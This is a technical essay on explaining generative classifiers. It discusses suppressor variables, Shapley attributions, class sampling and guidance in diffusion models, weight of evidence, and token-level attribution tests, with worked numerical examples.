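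Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, because it lets the model suppress noise in another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for brain recordings. In its first example, one channel records a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first. A surgeon who read the classifier's weights as a map of brain function could operate on the wrong area. In the second example, a channel without any class information gets twice the weight of the informative one. Its correlation with the label in the simulated data was 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

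Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example, in which a doctor tests for diabetes but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 and is independent of diabetes. For a generative classifier that has learned these distributions, the log-likelihood ratio for diabetes is 0.4 × (glucose − 105 − 0.4 × carbohydrates). A glucose reading of 125 after an average breakfast gives −1.6, which is evidence against diabetes. The same reading on an empty stomach gives +8, which is evidence for it. Carbohydrate intake can therefore change the classifier's decision, even though its distribution is the same in sampled diabetics and sampled non-diabetics.

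Something similar could happen with photographs, where warm lamplight makes an animal's white coat look cream. If the model generates cats and dogs under lamplight equally often, lighting looks like a shared feature, as fur does. But the classifier may still have to use the lighting to infer the coat's colour.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models, which describe how measurements arise from an underlying state, from backward models, which recover the state from the measurements. A generative classifier contains both. Its class-conditional distribution, from which samples are drawn, is a forward model, and its posterior is a backward model that infers the class from the input. In the Gaussian case, the average samples of A and B differ by μ_A − μ_B, which is (2, 0) in the example with x1 and x2. The decision weights are Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B), which is (2, −2). Haufe and colleagues correct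 misleading weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the data, and call the result an activation pattern. For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix, this pattern is proportional to μ_A − μ_B, the difference between the average samples.

### Whether a suppressor counts as an explanation

If x2 should not count as part of an explanation, samples correctly show no difference in it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) distinguish two meanings of "important" in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A feature can be important because it influences the model's decision, or because it is statistically related to the outcome the model predicts. They argue that a feature should count as important only if it has this statistical relation. In their example, the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, though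 the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who saw sex listed as important might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk.

Most attribution methods fail this requirement. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the output of common methods on a pair of Gaussian features like x1 and x2. Gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals all involve the suppressor. Activation patterns give it zero importance, as do some methods that average the model's output over all inputs with a given value of the feature. Wilming and colleagues also found that removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse. A common test of faithfulness removes the features an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's performance drops,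 so an explanation that marks the suppressor as important would pass.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) turn the requirement into a criterion called the statistical association property. A method has this property if a feature can get a non-zero score only when it is associated with the target on its own. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all, since the model may subtract it so that the output doesn't depend on it. In the example above, the log-likelihood ratio equals 2(s + e), which does not contain n.

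Under other definitions, x2 is important because removing it lowers the best achievable accuracy from 84% to 62%. *Penalized Generative Variable Selection* (2024) calls a feature unimportant only if the distribution of the label given the input stays the same without it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls a feature important if its absence degrades the model's performance.

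The two sides are considering different changes. If n itself were larger, x1 and x2 would both rise by the same amount and the output would not change. But if someone edits only x2 in the file, the log-likelihood ratio falls by 2 for every unit added.

This difference has a large effect on attributions. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, measure a feature's average effect on the output across every order in which features can be added. For features not yet added, the interventional version substitutes a baseline value or values drawn without regard to the known features, whereas the conditional version averages over values that are likely given the known features. For the input (2, 3) with zero as the baseline, the interventional version gives +4 to x1 and −6 to x2. When n has a variance of 9, the conditional version gives −0.6 to x1 and −1.4 to x2. Both pairs add up to −2, but x1 counts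 for class A in the interventional version and against it in the conditional version. It counts against A there because an x1 of 2 is lower than expected when x2 is 3.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that interventional and conditional values are the same only when the features are independent, and that interventional values are the natural choice for debugging a model. It also reports the objection that interventional values evaluate the model on feature combinations that never occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that interventional values were the better guide to changing a model's prediction, while conditional values recovered more of the true features in gene-activity data when the model relied on only a few features.

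The statistical association property also has a drawback, which Martin and Haufe concede. Features can be informative together even when none is informative alone. Their example, the product of two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, doesn't quite work, because either feature alone still changes the odds. An example that works is a class A whose members have exactly one of two features, and a class B whose members have both or neither. If the permitted combinations are equally common, each feature occurs in half the members of either class, so neither is associated with the label. A method with the property would have to give both features a score of zero, although together they determine the class. Martin and Haufe instead propose a version of Shapley values that uses knowledge of what causes what. This version can give features importance for their joint effect, but gives the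 breakfast no importance for diabetes.

Much of the dispute is about whether the explanation concerns the world or the model. An explanation for a doctor who wants to know what is associated with diabetes should not mention breakfast. Similarly, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses activation patterns to identify which brain connections are associated with a behaviour, and a connection that only cancels noise (a suppressor) would be misleading. Comparing class samples works well for such questions because it shows how the model's classes differ and leaves out the suppressor.

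A faithful explanation of why the classifier chose B for the input (2, 3) has to include x2, because editing x2 alone can change the label. Without x2, the only evidence left is an x1 of 2, which favours A. The critics still have a point about wording. As Haufe and colleagues observe, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex either to exploit the attribute or to remove its influence from other measurements. A bare score of −6 for x2 doesn't distinguish these cases, so a better explanation would be "x1 was high only because the noise was high, as x2 shows", which would be hard to misread as a claim that x2 causes class B.

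### What unlimited samples would show

A defender of sampling could reply that all these examples depend on looking at too little of the sample data. A scatter plot of x1 against x2 would show two parallel bands, one for each class, even though the x2 values alone look the same. More generally, unlimited samples from every class determine p(x|y), which together with the priors determines the posterior for every input and the effect of every change to an input. This includes the effects of suppressors and shared features. Even for the blended classifier, the 1% of samples from the original classes would eventually reveal how those classes differ.

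This reply is correct and is the best available, but it can require a very large number of samples. Suppose the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of samples in the two classes that have some yes-or-no feature. About four samples per class are enough to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the difference itself. After blending, the shares are 0.503 and 0.497, and the same relative precision takes about 56,000 samples per class. Counting is impractical for whole images, because if a model needs 647,000 bits to describe a photograph, one would expect to draw about 2 to the power of 647,000 samples before an exact copy appeared. Viewers would have to generalise from other pictures, which means fitting their own model.

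Even unlimited samples provide only the function p(x|y). Explaining a prediction also requires evaluating that function at the input, under the chosen class and at least one other, and finding which parts of the input account for the difference. A generative classifier already computes or approximates these values in order to classify, so estimating the function again from its samples is needlessly indirect.

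The patient with a glucose reading of 125 and a carbohydrate intake of 60 shows what the evaluation adds. The reading is 40 above the baseline of 85. Breakfast accounts for 24 of this (0.4 × 60), which leaves 16. The evidence counts against diabetes because 16 is closer to zero than to the 40 that diabetes would add. Someone could estimate the 85, the 0.4 and the 40 from enough sampled patients, but the 125 and the 60 have to come from the patient being classified.

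## Inspection of trained models: what class samples have revealed

Li and colleagues claim that sampling is a built-in method of interpretation, and they support this with pictures from one trained model, their hair-colour classifier. It decides whether a person is blond in portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. CelebA contains very few blond men, so gender is a shortcut, because a classifier that labels every man "not blond" will rarely be wrong about men.

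### One picture at successive stages of training

The classifier is a diffusion model with 395 million parameters. Li and colleagues saved copies of it (checkpoints) during training and generated pictures from them, using the same starting noise each time. Their sampling method, DDIM, adds no further randomness, so any difference between two pictures must come from the training between them. From the last picture they concluded that blond men had become more probable, and that the model now tied hair colour less closely to gender.

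Fixing the starting noise is a sensible control, but it shows the result for only one noise. With this kind of sampler, some starting noises lead to women and others to men, and the share of men among the samples is the share of noises that lead to men. If one noise leads to a woman at an early checkpoint and to a man at a later one, other noises may have switched the other way, so the share of men may not have risen. The final share is also uncertain. If the noise was chosen at random, a single man is good evidence only that men make up more than about 5% of the samples. Li and colleagues report no count of men at any checkpoint.

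Even a real increase in blond men among the samples would be hard to interpret. A model that fitted the data perfectly would generate blond men as rarely as they occur among the blond people in CelebA, and being a man would still count heavily against "blond". So an increase might only mean that the early checkpoints generated blond men even more rarely than they occur in the data. The model's error on held-out images fell over the same period, which fits this explanation at least as well as the idea that the model was relying less on the shortcut.

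The accuracy figures suggest that gender still mattered at the end of training. The generative classifier got 91.2% of ordinary test images right, but only 69.4% in its worst group. An ordinary discriminative network got 92.4% and 50.5%, so the generative classifier depended much less on the shortcut. But a gap of about 22 points remained, though some of it may be because one group is harder for other reasons. A discriminative network trained with blond and non-blond images sampled equally reached 68.9% in its worst group, almost the same as the generative classifier. Li and colleagues also plot the worst-group accuracy of individual checkpoints, but they don't match those checkpoints to the pictures, which would have helped check what the pictures seem to show.

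The 2023 diffusion paper cited for the interpretability claim adds little support for it, because the paper's experiment on interpretation draws no class samples. In that paper, Li and colleagues say that almost everyone already used diffusion models for sampling and neglected their use for density estimation.

### Counting features over many samples

A stronger audit for shortcuts would draw many samples of both classes, record each person's gender, and compare the shares of men. Suppose again that men make up 2% of the samples labelled "blond" and 50% of the others. If further training raised the 2% to 4%, the auditor would need about 580 blond samples from each checkpoint to measure the difference with a standard error of half its size. If gender is independent of the other features within each class, this change would reduce the contribution of being a man only from −3.2 to −2.5, so most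 of the shortcut would remain.

Someone also has to label the person in each picture as a man or a woman. People could do this by hand, but for thousands of pictures an auditor would probably use a second classifier, whose mistakes matter a great deal when one group is small. If it mistook 2% of women for men, a true share of 2% men would come out as about 4%. The auditor should also count the training images the same way, to check whether the samples show anything that the data don't.

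The counts also need to cover more than the suspected shortcut, as an artificial dataset in the 2025 paper illustrates. Its core feature is +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. A shortcut feature agrees with the class in 90% of cases, and the remaining features are pure noise. Li and colleagues fitted linear discriminant analysis to these data and found it almost equally accurate whether or not the shortcut agreed with the class. When they raised the standard deviation of the core feature's noise to 0.6, the method did consistently worse than logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, both overall and when the shortcut was wrong.

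The change follows from the weights that discriminant analysis approaches with unlimited data. With the smaller standard deviation, a typical core feature contributes 89 to the log-likelihood ratio and the shortcut contributes 4.4, so the shortcut almost never decides the label. With the larger one, the core feature contributes only 5.6 and the shortcut still contributes 4.4. In both cases the shortcut would agree with the class in about nine samples out of ten. An auditor who counted only how often they agree would get the same result for a classifier whose labels barely depend on the shortcut and for one that often makes errors because of it. To tell them apart, the auditor would also have to measure how reliable the core feature is.

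An audit of the hair-colour classifier would record the person's gender and how blond the hair looks in each sample, then check whether the two vary together within a class. This could show fairly accurately how gender affects the classifier's labels in general. It would not settle whether gender decided a particular man's label, because that depends on how clearly blond his hair is in the photograph.

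### Good pictures and good classification

An auditor might at least hope that a model with convincing samples is also a good classifier, or that obvious flaws in the samples are a warning. Neither is reliable. The first picture in the CelebA sequence has clear visual artefacts, yet the model already had 90% class-balanced accuracy, which gives blond and non-blond images equal weight. Li and colleagues explain that the correct class only has to make the photograph more probable than the other class does, so both probabilities can be poor. (Their blend of a classifier with an unrelated distribution is the extreme case.)

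A result from the 2023 paper suggests another reason. When Li and colleagues classified photographs of pets using a single noise level, accuracy was highest at intermediate levels. A sampler has to work well at every level, including the low levels in its last steps, which add fine detail. Errors in those steps could spoil a picture without much effect on classification.

A better classifier is sometimes a much worse model of its inputs. In the flows of Mackowiak and colleagues, putting more weight on correct labels improved accuracy but raised the number of bits needed to describe each colour value to as many as 47, compared with 2.59 for a flow trained with no weight on labels. Most of the accuracy came with a small increase in bits. Raising the weight, β, from 1 to 2 improved accuracy by 4.4 points and added 1.8 bits, whereas raising it from 32 to infinity improved accuracy by 0.1 points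 and added 24.3 bits.

An ordinary uncompressed image file uses 8 bits for each colour value. A model that needs more than 8 fits photographs less well than one that treats every colour value as equally likely. The five most accurate flows in the series, which are those with a β of 4 or more, all need more than 8. Their samples come from a distribution that fits real photographs very badly, although their labels are good.

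The opposite failure also occurs. Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, pointed out that a model trained only to make its inputs probable may make too little use of the class. Knowing the label saves very few of the bits needed to encode a photograph, so such a model can get an excellent score for fit and still be poor at distinguishing breeds.

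Chen, Inouye and Gao found a clear case of this in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, where they compared four sizes of the same autoregressive image model on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy and Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. The last two columns are for the same models after further training that makes each image more probable under its own label and less probable under a wrong one.

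| Model size | Accuracy | FID | Accuracy after further training | FID after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 83.30% | 12.00 | 88.68% | 4.03 |
| Second | 80.80% | 8.48 | 88.90% | 3.02 |
| Third | 75.68% | 6.20 | 84.92% | 2.63 |
| Largest | 64.96% | 5.26 | 71.64% | 2.54 |

Before the further training, each increase in model size improved the samples but made classification less accurate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting an image in stages, from coarse to fine. A large model can predict the next stage from the structure already there, even when given the wrong class label. The image's probability then rises under both the right and the wrong label, so the label makes less difference. The larger models increasingly confused similar classes, such as cocks with hens. Someone choosing among the four classifiers by their samples would presumably prefer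 the largest, which was the least accurate.

But samples and accuracy can also improve together. The further training improved both at every size. On CelebA, the diffusion model's error on held-out images fell as its accuracy rose, and on Waterbirds the error rose again through overfitting while accuracy fell. Those correlations come from following one model through its training, whereas the results for the flows and the autoregressive models compare different models. Held-out error is also measured over many real images, so a viewer can't judge it from a few generated ones.

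### Guidance

The pictures that people usually see from a diffusion model are a further step away from its classifications, because most of them use guidance. During training, the label is now and then replaced by a blank one, written ∅, so that the network also learns to predict noise without knowing the class. At each step of sampling, the guided prediction is

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · [ ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅) ]

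The difference in brackets is the effect of the label, and s is the guidance strength. With s = 1, the blank predictions cancel and the result is an ordinary sample. A higher s exaggerates the effect of the label. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to justify this, since moving further in the direction of the label's effect makes the class more probable given the image.

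According to the same work, a guidance strength of 1.5 improves the FID of DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27. DiT is the ImageNet model that Li and colleagues turned into a classifier. The guided pictures hide some faults of the unguided model, which is the one the classifier uses to score photographs. Users still have good reason to prefer guided pictures, because they look more like real photographs than the ordinary samples do. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) adds that a strength above 1 often makes samples less diverse and their colours too saturated.

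In the usual account, guidance draws samples from a sharpened distribution proportional to

p(x|y)^s · p(x)^(1−s)

which favours inputs with a high posterior for the class. Among the toy cats, sharpening with s = 2 raises the share with pointed ears from 90% to 98% and the share on a sofa from 60% to 63%, if cats and dogs are equally common. With s = 4 the shares are 99.9% and 67%. One cat in ten lacks pointed ears in the distribution that classifies, but fewer than one in a thousand does in the sharpened one. For an audit this is the wrong kind of distortion. An auditor who is looking for blond men wants to know how the model treats unusual members of a class, and those are the first to disappear if the model thinks them less likely to be blond.

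Guided samples also don't follow the sharpened distribution exactly. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that two common samplers give different results with guidance, and that neither produces the sharpened distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the sampler combines the conditional and unconditional distributions after noise has been added to each, which isn't equivalent to combining them first and then adding noise. An auditor therefore can't recover the frequencies in p(x|y) just by undoing the sharpening.

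Chen and colleagues found that using the guided predictions for classification as well as for sampling lowered accuracy. They give no figures for the drop, but note that the 2023 diffusion paper reports the same result. They hypothesize that guidance concentrates on the part of the distribution that makes attractive pictures, at the expense of estimating how probable other images are. A classifier has to score unattractive photographs too. Samples used to inspect a classifier should therefore be unguided, even if they look worse.

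### Samples chosen by the classifier's confidence

Class samples ignore the posterior, but one can also choose samples by it. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, let the user specify a prediction, such as 50% "corgi" and 50% "bread", and then search for realistic inputs that receive it. If f(x) is the classifier's output, the method samples from

p(x | f(x) = target) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = target | x)

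Booth and colleagues' method accepts outputs close to the target because exact matches are too rare to find. The input distribution p(x) can come from any generator, and they tested the method on discriminative classifiers with separate generators. A generative classifier could serve as both the classifier and the generator.

This kind of search can find behaviour that a test set misses. Among 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, Booth and colleagues found only 12 for which their classifier's prediction was ambiguous between two digits, and these covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Their method found ambiguous images for 38 pairs, but with a generator that makes rather blurry pictures. With a sharper generator the search rarely succeeded, and after a follow-up experiment they concluded that the classifier seldom gives ambiguous predictions for sharp, realistic digits.

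Booth and colleagues also looked for confident mistakes. A clothing classifier trained without any bags classified some bags as ankle boots with high confidence, a confusion that the usual test-set evaluation did not reveal. For auditing, such cases are more useful than typical members of a class because they show where the classifier goes wrong. But they warn that failing to find bad samples doesn't mean the classifier has no defects. The method also works only with generators that have few latent dimensions.

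In Booth and colleagues' best example, the classifier counts objects in computer-drawn scenes. Sampling found a scene of cylinders and cubes that the classifier was 97.1% confident contained one sphere. The scene alone doesn't show which object was responsible, so they computed a saliency map, which highlighted a small red cylinder. When they removed that cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. They describe finding interesting inputs and explaining them as separate stages, and their method is meant only for finding the inputs.

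Someone who already has a photograph and a label doesn't need the first stage. They could ask for other inputs with the same confidence, which would narrow the inputs down more than the label does, but inputs can get the same confidence for different reasons. In the classifier whose log-likelihood ratio is 2(x1 − x2), the inputs (−1, 0) and (2, 3) both have a ratio of −2, but in (−1, 0) x1 favours class B by itself.

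### Canonical images

Another approach is to remove the parts of a picture that are irrelevant to its class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, propose a method for this called CLARID. It starts from a training image and its true label, and runs the diffusion sampler backwards to get a noisy version of the image. It then finds the directions in which small changes to the noisy version most affect the network's internal features. Because the network has the class label throughout, Xu and colleagues assume that these directions change the picture's appearance but not its class. CLARID removes them and uses guidance to generate a new image from what is left. In their example of a tench, a kind of fish, the new image keeps the fish but not the angler behind it.

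On artificial data in which each class was a short line blurred by noise, CLARID moved most samples of one class onto a line inside that class, while guidance mainly moved them away from the other class. An ordinary image classifier trained with the help of canonical images got 83.6% right on photographs with shuffled backgrounds, compared with 81.1% for a network trained without this help. Using guided images in the same way gave 82.6%, so removing the extra directions accounts for only about one percentage point of the improvement. This is modest evidence that canonical images contain less background, but not evidence about which features the diffusion model would use to classify a photograph.

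Unlike class samples, canonical images depend on the particular input, so two photographs of tench can give different ones. One could therefore apply CLARID to a new photograph, using the predicted label in place of the true one. If the model misclassified the photograph, the true label would lead to a picture of a class the model did not predict. Xu and colleagues also report that the method sometimes selects poor settings and produces artefacts.

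A more basic problem is that CLARID chooses what to remove by looking for large changes in the network's features under one label, without comparing that label with another. Suppose a classifier recognises tench mainly by the anglers who hold them. The angler is then the most important part of the explanation, but CLARID could remove him as clutter and leave only the fish. That image would be worse for auditing shortcuts than an ordinary sample, which would at least show the angler. Whether he mattered for a given photograph depends on how much removing him changes the log-likelihood ratio between "tench" and the next most likely class, and CLARID doesn't calculate that ratio.

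## Measured tests: dividing the evidence among the parts of one input

A generative classifier that labels a photograph "tench" already has the log-likelihood ratio between "tench" and the next most likely class. Splitting this ratio among the parts of the photograph gives an attribution for that photograph. The split is simple and its meaning is clear with naive Bayes. The ratio can also be split with flows and autoregressive models, but each part's share is harder to interpret.

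### Weight of evidence

Because naive Bayes assumes independent features, the ratio is a sum with one term per feature:

log p(x|A) − log p(x|B) = Σ_i [ log p(x_i|A) − log p(x_i|B) ]

These terms are the contributions that distinguished (1,1,0) from (1,0,1) in the three-feature example. They also predict the effect of any edit, because changing one feature changes only that feature's term.

The statistician I. J. Good popularised such log-ratios between 1950 and 1985 under the name "weight of evidence". Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed them as explanations of a classifier's predictions. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, developed the proposal into a full method and traced the concept back to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878. For a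 hypothesis h and evidence e, with O standing for odds,

woe(h : e) = log [ O(h|e) / O(h) ] = log [ p(e|h) / p(e|not h) ]

If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight of evidence is log 2, or about 0.69. Equivalently, a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it. The weight doesn't depend on how common flu is. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that explain the posterior, because a posterior mixes the evidence with base rates, which people tend to neglect.

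Ten machine-learning practitioners used the method to examine a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, but most could still answer questions about the model's predictions. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

For inputs with many features, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest grouping the features and hiding small weights. They mention Good's rule of thumb of 2 as a cut-off, which in natural logarithms is a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. By that rule, an explanation of the toy cat photograph would omit both the ears (1.10) and the sofa (0.18), which are the only evidence in the example.

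With more than two classes, one also has to choose which classes to contrast the label with. Contrasting "flu" with every other disease at once would be uninformative, so the method rules out classes in stages. In the paper's example, the first stage explains why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, and the second explains why it is flu rather than another viral disease. If each stage rules out about half of the remaining classes, 1,000 classes take about ten stages.

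For a group of classes, however, the weight of evidence again depends on the priors, because the likelihood of the symptoms under "any bacterial disease" is an average over those diseases weighted by their priors. Features that are independent within each disease may also be dependent within the group, and then their separate weights no longer add up to the total. Comparing the label only with the runner-up avoids both problems but doesn't explain why the other classes scored lower.

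The absence of a feature can also be evidence. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to monitoring the nuclear test ban treaty. Software proposes seismic events from the signals of several stations, and in the paper's data, experts later rejected more than 58% of the proposed events. A common reason to doubt an event is that a station that should have detected it recorded nothing. The method scores how well a proposed event fits a physical model of real events, with separate scores for what the stations recorded and what they missed. A simple discriminative classifier then weighs these scores, so they explain the inputs to the decision more directly than the decision itself.

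### Dependent features

When features depend on each other within a class, the ratio still splits, but each term has to take the earlier features into account:

log p(x|A) − log p(x|B) = Σ_i [ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, A) − log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, B) ]

The order changes the individual terms but not their total. In the suppressor example, x2 measures only the noise in x1, and the log-likelihood ratio for the input (2, 3) is −2. If x1 comes first and the noise has a variance of 9, x1 contributes +0.4 and x2 contributes −2.4. If x2 comes first, it contributes 0, because its distribution is the same in both classes, and x1 contributes −2. Changing the order therefore turns x1 from weak evidence for class A into strong evidence for class B.

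Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order might affect the values. They suggest choosing it using known independence between features, or otherwise at random or by the size of the weights. If a model provides only the likelihood of each feature alone, they use naive Bayes instead. In the suppressor example, naive Bayes would give +0.4 for x1 and 0 for x2, a total of +0.4 in favour of A, although the classifier chose B.

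For a discriminative classifier, the method also needs a second model to estimate the likelihoods from the classifier's predictions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that these estimates improve with more data and get worse as features are added. But their experiment used naive Bayes for both the classifier and the estimator, so it doesn't measure the error from wrongly assuming independence. A generative classifier supplies its own likelihoods, so it avoids the error introduced by a second model.

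### Heatmaps from a normalizing flow

The flow of Mackowiak and colleagues doesn't need an order, because it measures how well an image fits a class by a squared distance, and a squared distance is already a sum. The last layers of the network produce a 7 by 7 grid of cells with 3,072 numbers each. A fixed transform, the discrete cosine transform, turns the grid into the code z, and each class y has a centre μ_y in the space of codes. Then

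log p(x|y) = −½ ‖z − μ_y‖² + log |det J| + C

where J is the Jacobian of the network. The last two terms are the same for every class, so only the distance to the class centre affects the label. The cosine transform preserves distances, which means that one can undo it and measure the distance on the grid. Let w_kl(y) be the difference between the image and the class centre in the cell at row k and column l. The log-likelihood ratio is then a sum over the 49 cells:

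log p(x|A) − log p(x|B) = Σ_kl ½ [ ‖w_kl(B)‖² − ‖w_kl(A)‖² ]

A cell with squared distances of 10 for class A and 14 for class B contributes 2 in favour of A. A cell with squared distances of 12 for A and 9 for B contributes 1.5 in favour of B.

Mackowiak and colleagues display one map per class, and the cells of each map add up to the logarithm of the posterior. This total requires subtracting the denominator of Bayes' rule, a single number for the whole image that has no natural division among the cells. Dividing it evenly makes the maps for different classes hard to tell apart by eye, so they chose a formula that gives better contrast. The bright and dark areas in a single map therefore depend partly on that choice. The difference between two maps does not, because the amount subtracted from a given cell is the same in both and cancels, leaving the cell's share of the log-likelihood ratio.

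Mackowiak and colleagues regard the maps as another representation of the model's output, unlike post-hoc explanations that a separate algorithm computes. In one example, the photograph shows a limpkin, a wading bird, and the model assigns a posterior probability of 33.1% to "limpkin" and 23.3% to "vulture". The bird's head supports "limpkin", but its feathers fit a vulture or an eagle better.

A bright cell on the grid may not mark the part of the photograph that mattered, however. By the last layer, each cell can draw on an area up to 538 pixels wide, and the image is only 224 pixels wide, so even a corner cell could in principle respond to every pixel.

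In an appendix, Mackowiak and colleagues report how strongly small changes to each pixel affect a cell near the centre, averaged over test images. For flows with a β (the weight on correct labels) of 4 or less, the effect falls to half its peak within a band 64 pixels wide. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so in these models a bright cell probably marks roughly the right area. At higher values of β, which give somewhat better accuracy, the sensitive area is wider and more like that of an ordinary ResNet.

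But the sensitivity extends beyond the half-peak width. If it had a Gaussian shape, half of the total would lie outside a circle 64 pixels across. The measurement also covers all the features in a cell, whether or not they help to separate two given classes. Checking a map for one photograph would require altering the area under a bright cell and seeing whether the ratio changed accordingly. Mackowiak and colleagues illustrate the maps with examples but don't report such a test.

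### Token-wise mutual information

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* does include a measured comparison with other attribution methods. Its model describes an image by 680 tokens, arranged in a series of grids from coarse to fine. Let r_k be the grid at scale k, and r_k(i,j) one token in it. The token-wise mutual information (TMI) between this token and the label y is

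TMI = log [ p(r_k(i,j) | r_1, …, r_{k−1}, y) / p(r_k(i,j) | r_1, …, r_{k−1}) ]

The numerator is the probability of the token given the coarser grids and the label, and the denominator is its probability given the coarser grids alone. A positive value means that the label made the token easier to predict. Since the whole image is already known, the model can score all of its tokens in a single pass, so a complete map takes only two passes, one with the label and one without.

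Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 with the label "little blue heron", 0.01 with no label and 0.005 with the label "goose". Its TMI is log 2, or 0.69, for the heron and −0.69 for the goose. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.39, the token's evidence for heron over goose. The probability with no label cancels out in the subtraction, so the differences for all 680 tokens add up to the log-likelihood ratio between the two labels, which is the weight of evidence.

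The map for a single class is harder to interpret. Its token values add up to log p(x|y) − log p(x), which by Bayes' rule should equal log p(y|x) − log p(y). This holds only if the model's predictions without a label match the average of its predictions over all labels, which isn't guaranteed. More importantly, a feature can have an equally high TMI for two classes and so not help decide between them. For example, the labels "heron" and "goose" may both make a long neck more likely than it would be without a label.

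In one example from Chen and colleagues, the classifier labels a photograph of a green mamba correctly because of the snake's head, not the green leaf behind it. In another, a laptop in a picture of a modem misleads the classifier. A developer could not have learned either fact from sampled mambas or modems.

A map can locate the evidence less precisely on coarser grids. The first five grids have 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 tokens, and the single token in the first grid covers the whole image. Chen and colleagues found that the correct class was among the ten most likely about as often when they used only the first few grids as when they used all of them. Much of the evidence that separates a tench from a hen may therefore belong to tokens that cover large parts of the image.

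### Insertion and deletion tests

To evaluate the maps, Chen and colleagues used two tests from 2018. The insertion test starts with no tokens and adds them one by one, beginning with those the attribution method scores highest. The deletion test starts with all the tokens and removes the highest-scoring ones first. Both tests track the probability of the correct class at each step, and the score is the area under that curve. A good attribution should make the probability rise quickly on insertion and fall quickly on deletion, so a high insertion score and a low deletion score are best.

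The comparison included SHAP and LIME. LIME switches off random sets of tokens, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attributions. Both methods used 5,000 such perturbations. The scores are averages over images from 100 ImageNet classes, and the fine-tuned model is the one trained further to make images less probable under wrong labels.

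| Model | Test | LIME | SHAP | TMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Before fine-tuning | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| After fine-tuning | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.944 |
| After fine-tuning | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.614 | 0.746 | 0.605 |

TMI came first on both tests for the fine-tuned model, but it beat LIME by only 0.005 on insertion and 0.009 on deletion, and the paper gives no margins of error. Before fine-tuning, LIME was clearly better on both. The results show that TMI can compete with established methods on at least one of the two models. They are weaker evidence that TMI identifies what mattered in a photograph, because of how the tests work.

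The tests never change the photograph. Chen and colleagues compute the log-likelihood of every token once, and a "removed" token is simply one whose term they leave out of the sum:

log p(x|y, M) = Σ_t m_t · log p(token t | coarser grids, y)

Here M is the set of switches m_t, each 1 if its token is kept and 0 if it is removed. Removing the tokens for a heron's beak removes their own terms, but the finer tokens keep the terms that the model computed with the beak present. The test therefore doesn't show how the classifier would label the same heron without a beak. Chen and colleagues say this design is efficient and avoids giving the model altered sequences unlike those it was trained on. Such sequences are a real difficulty with the usual form of the tests.

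The design also favours attributions made from the same terms. With only two classes, the probability of the correct one depends on the sum of the contrasts of the remaining tokens, so ranking tokens by their contrast is the best possible ranking at every step of both tests. This would be true even if the contrasts located nothing meaningful in the photograph.

TMI has no such guarantee with 100 classes, because it compares having the label with having no label, while the probability in the test depends on the other 99 classes. LIME fits that probability directly, which may explain why it did better before fine-tuning.

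The scores depend on the strength of the evidence as well as on the ranking. Suppose that 100 tokens each contribute 0.1 to the log-likelihood ratio between two equally common classes. No ranking is better than any other, yet the insertion and deletion scores are both about 0.93. If each token contributed 0.01, both scores would be about 0.62.

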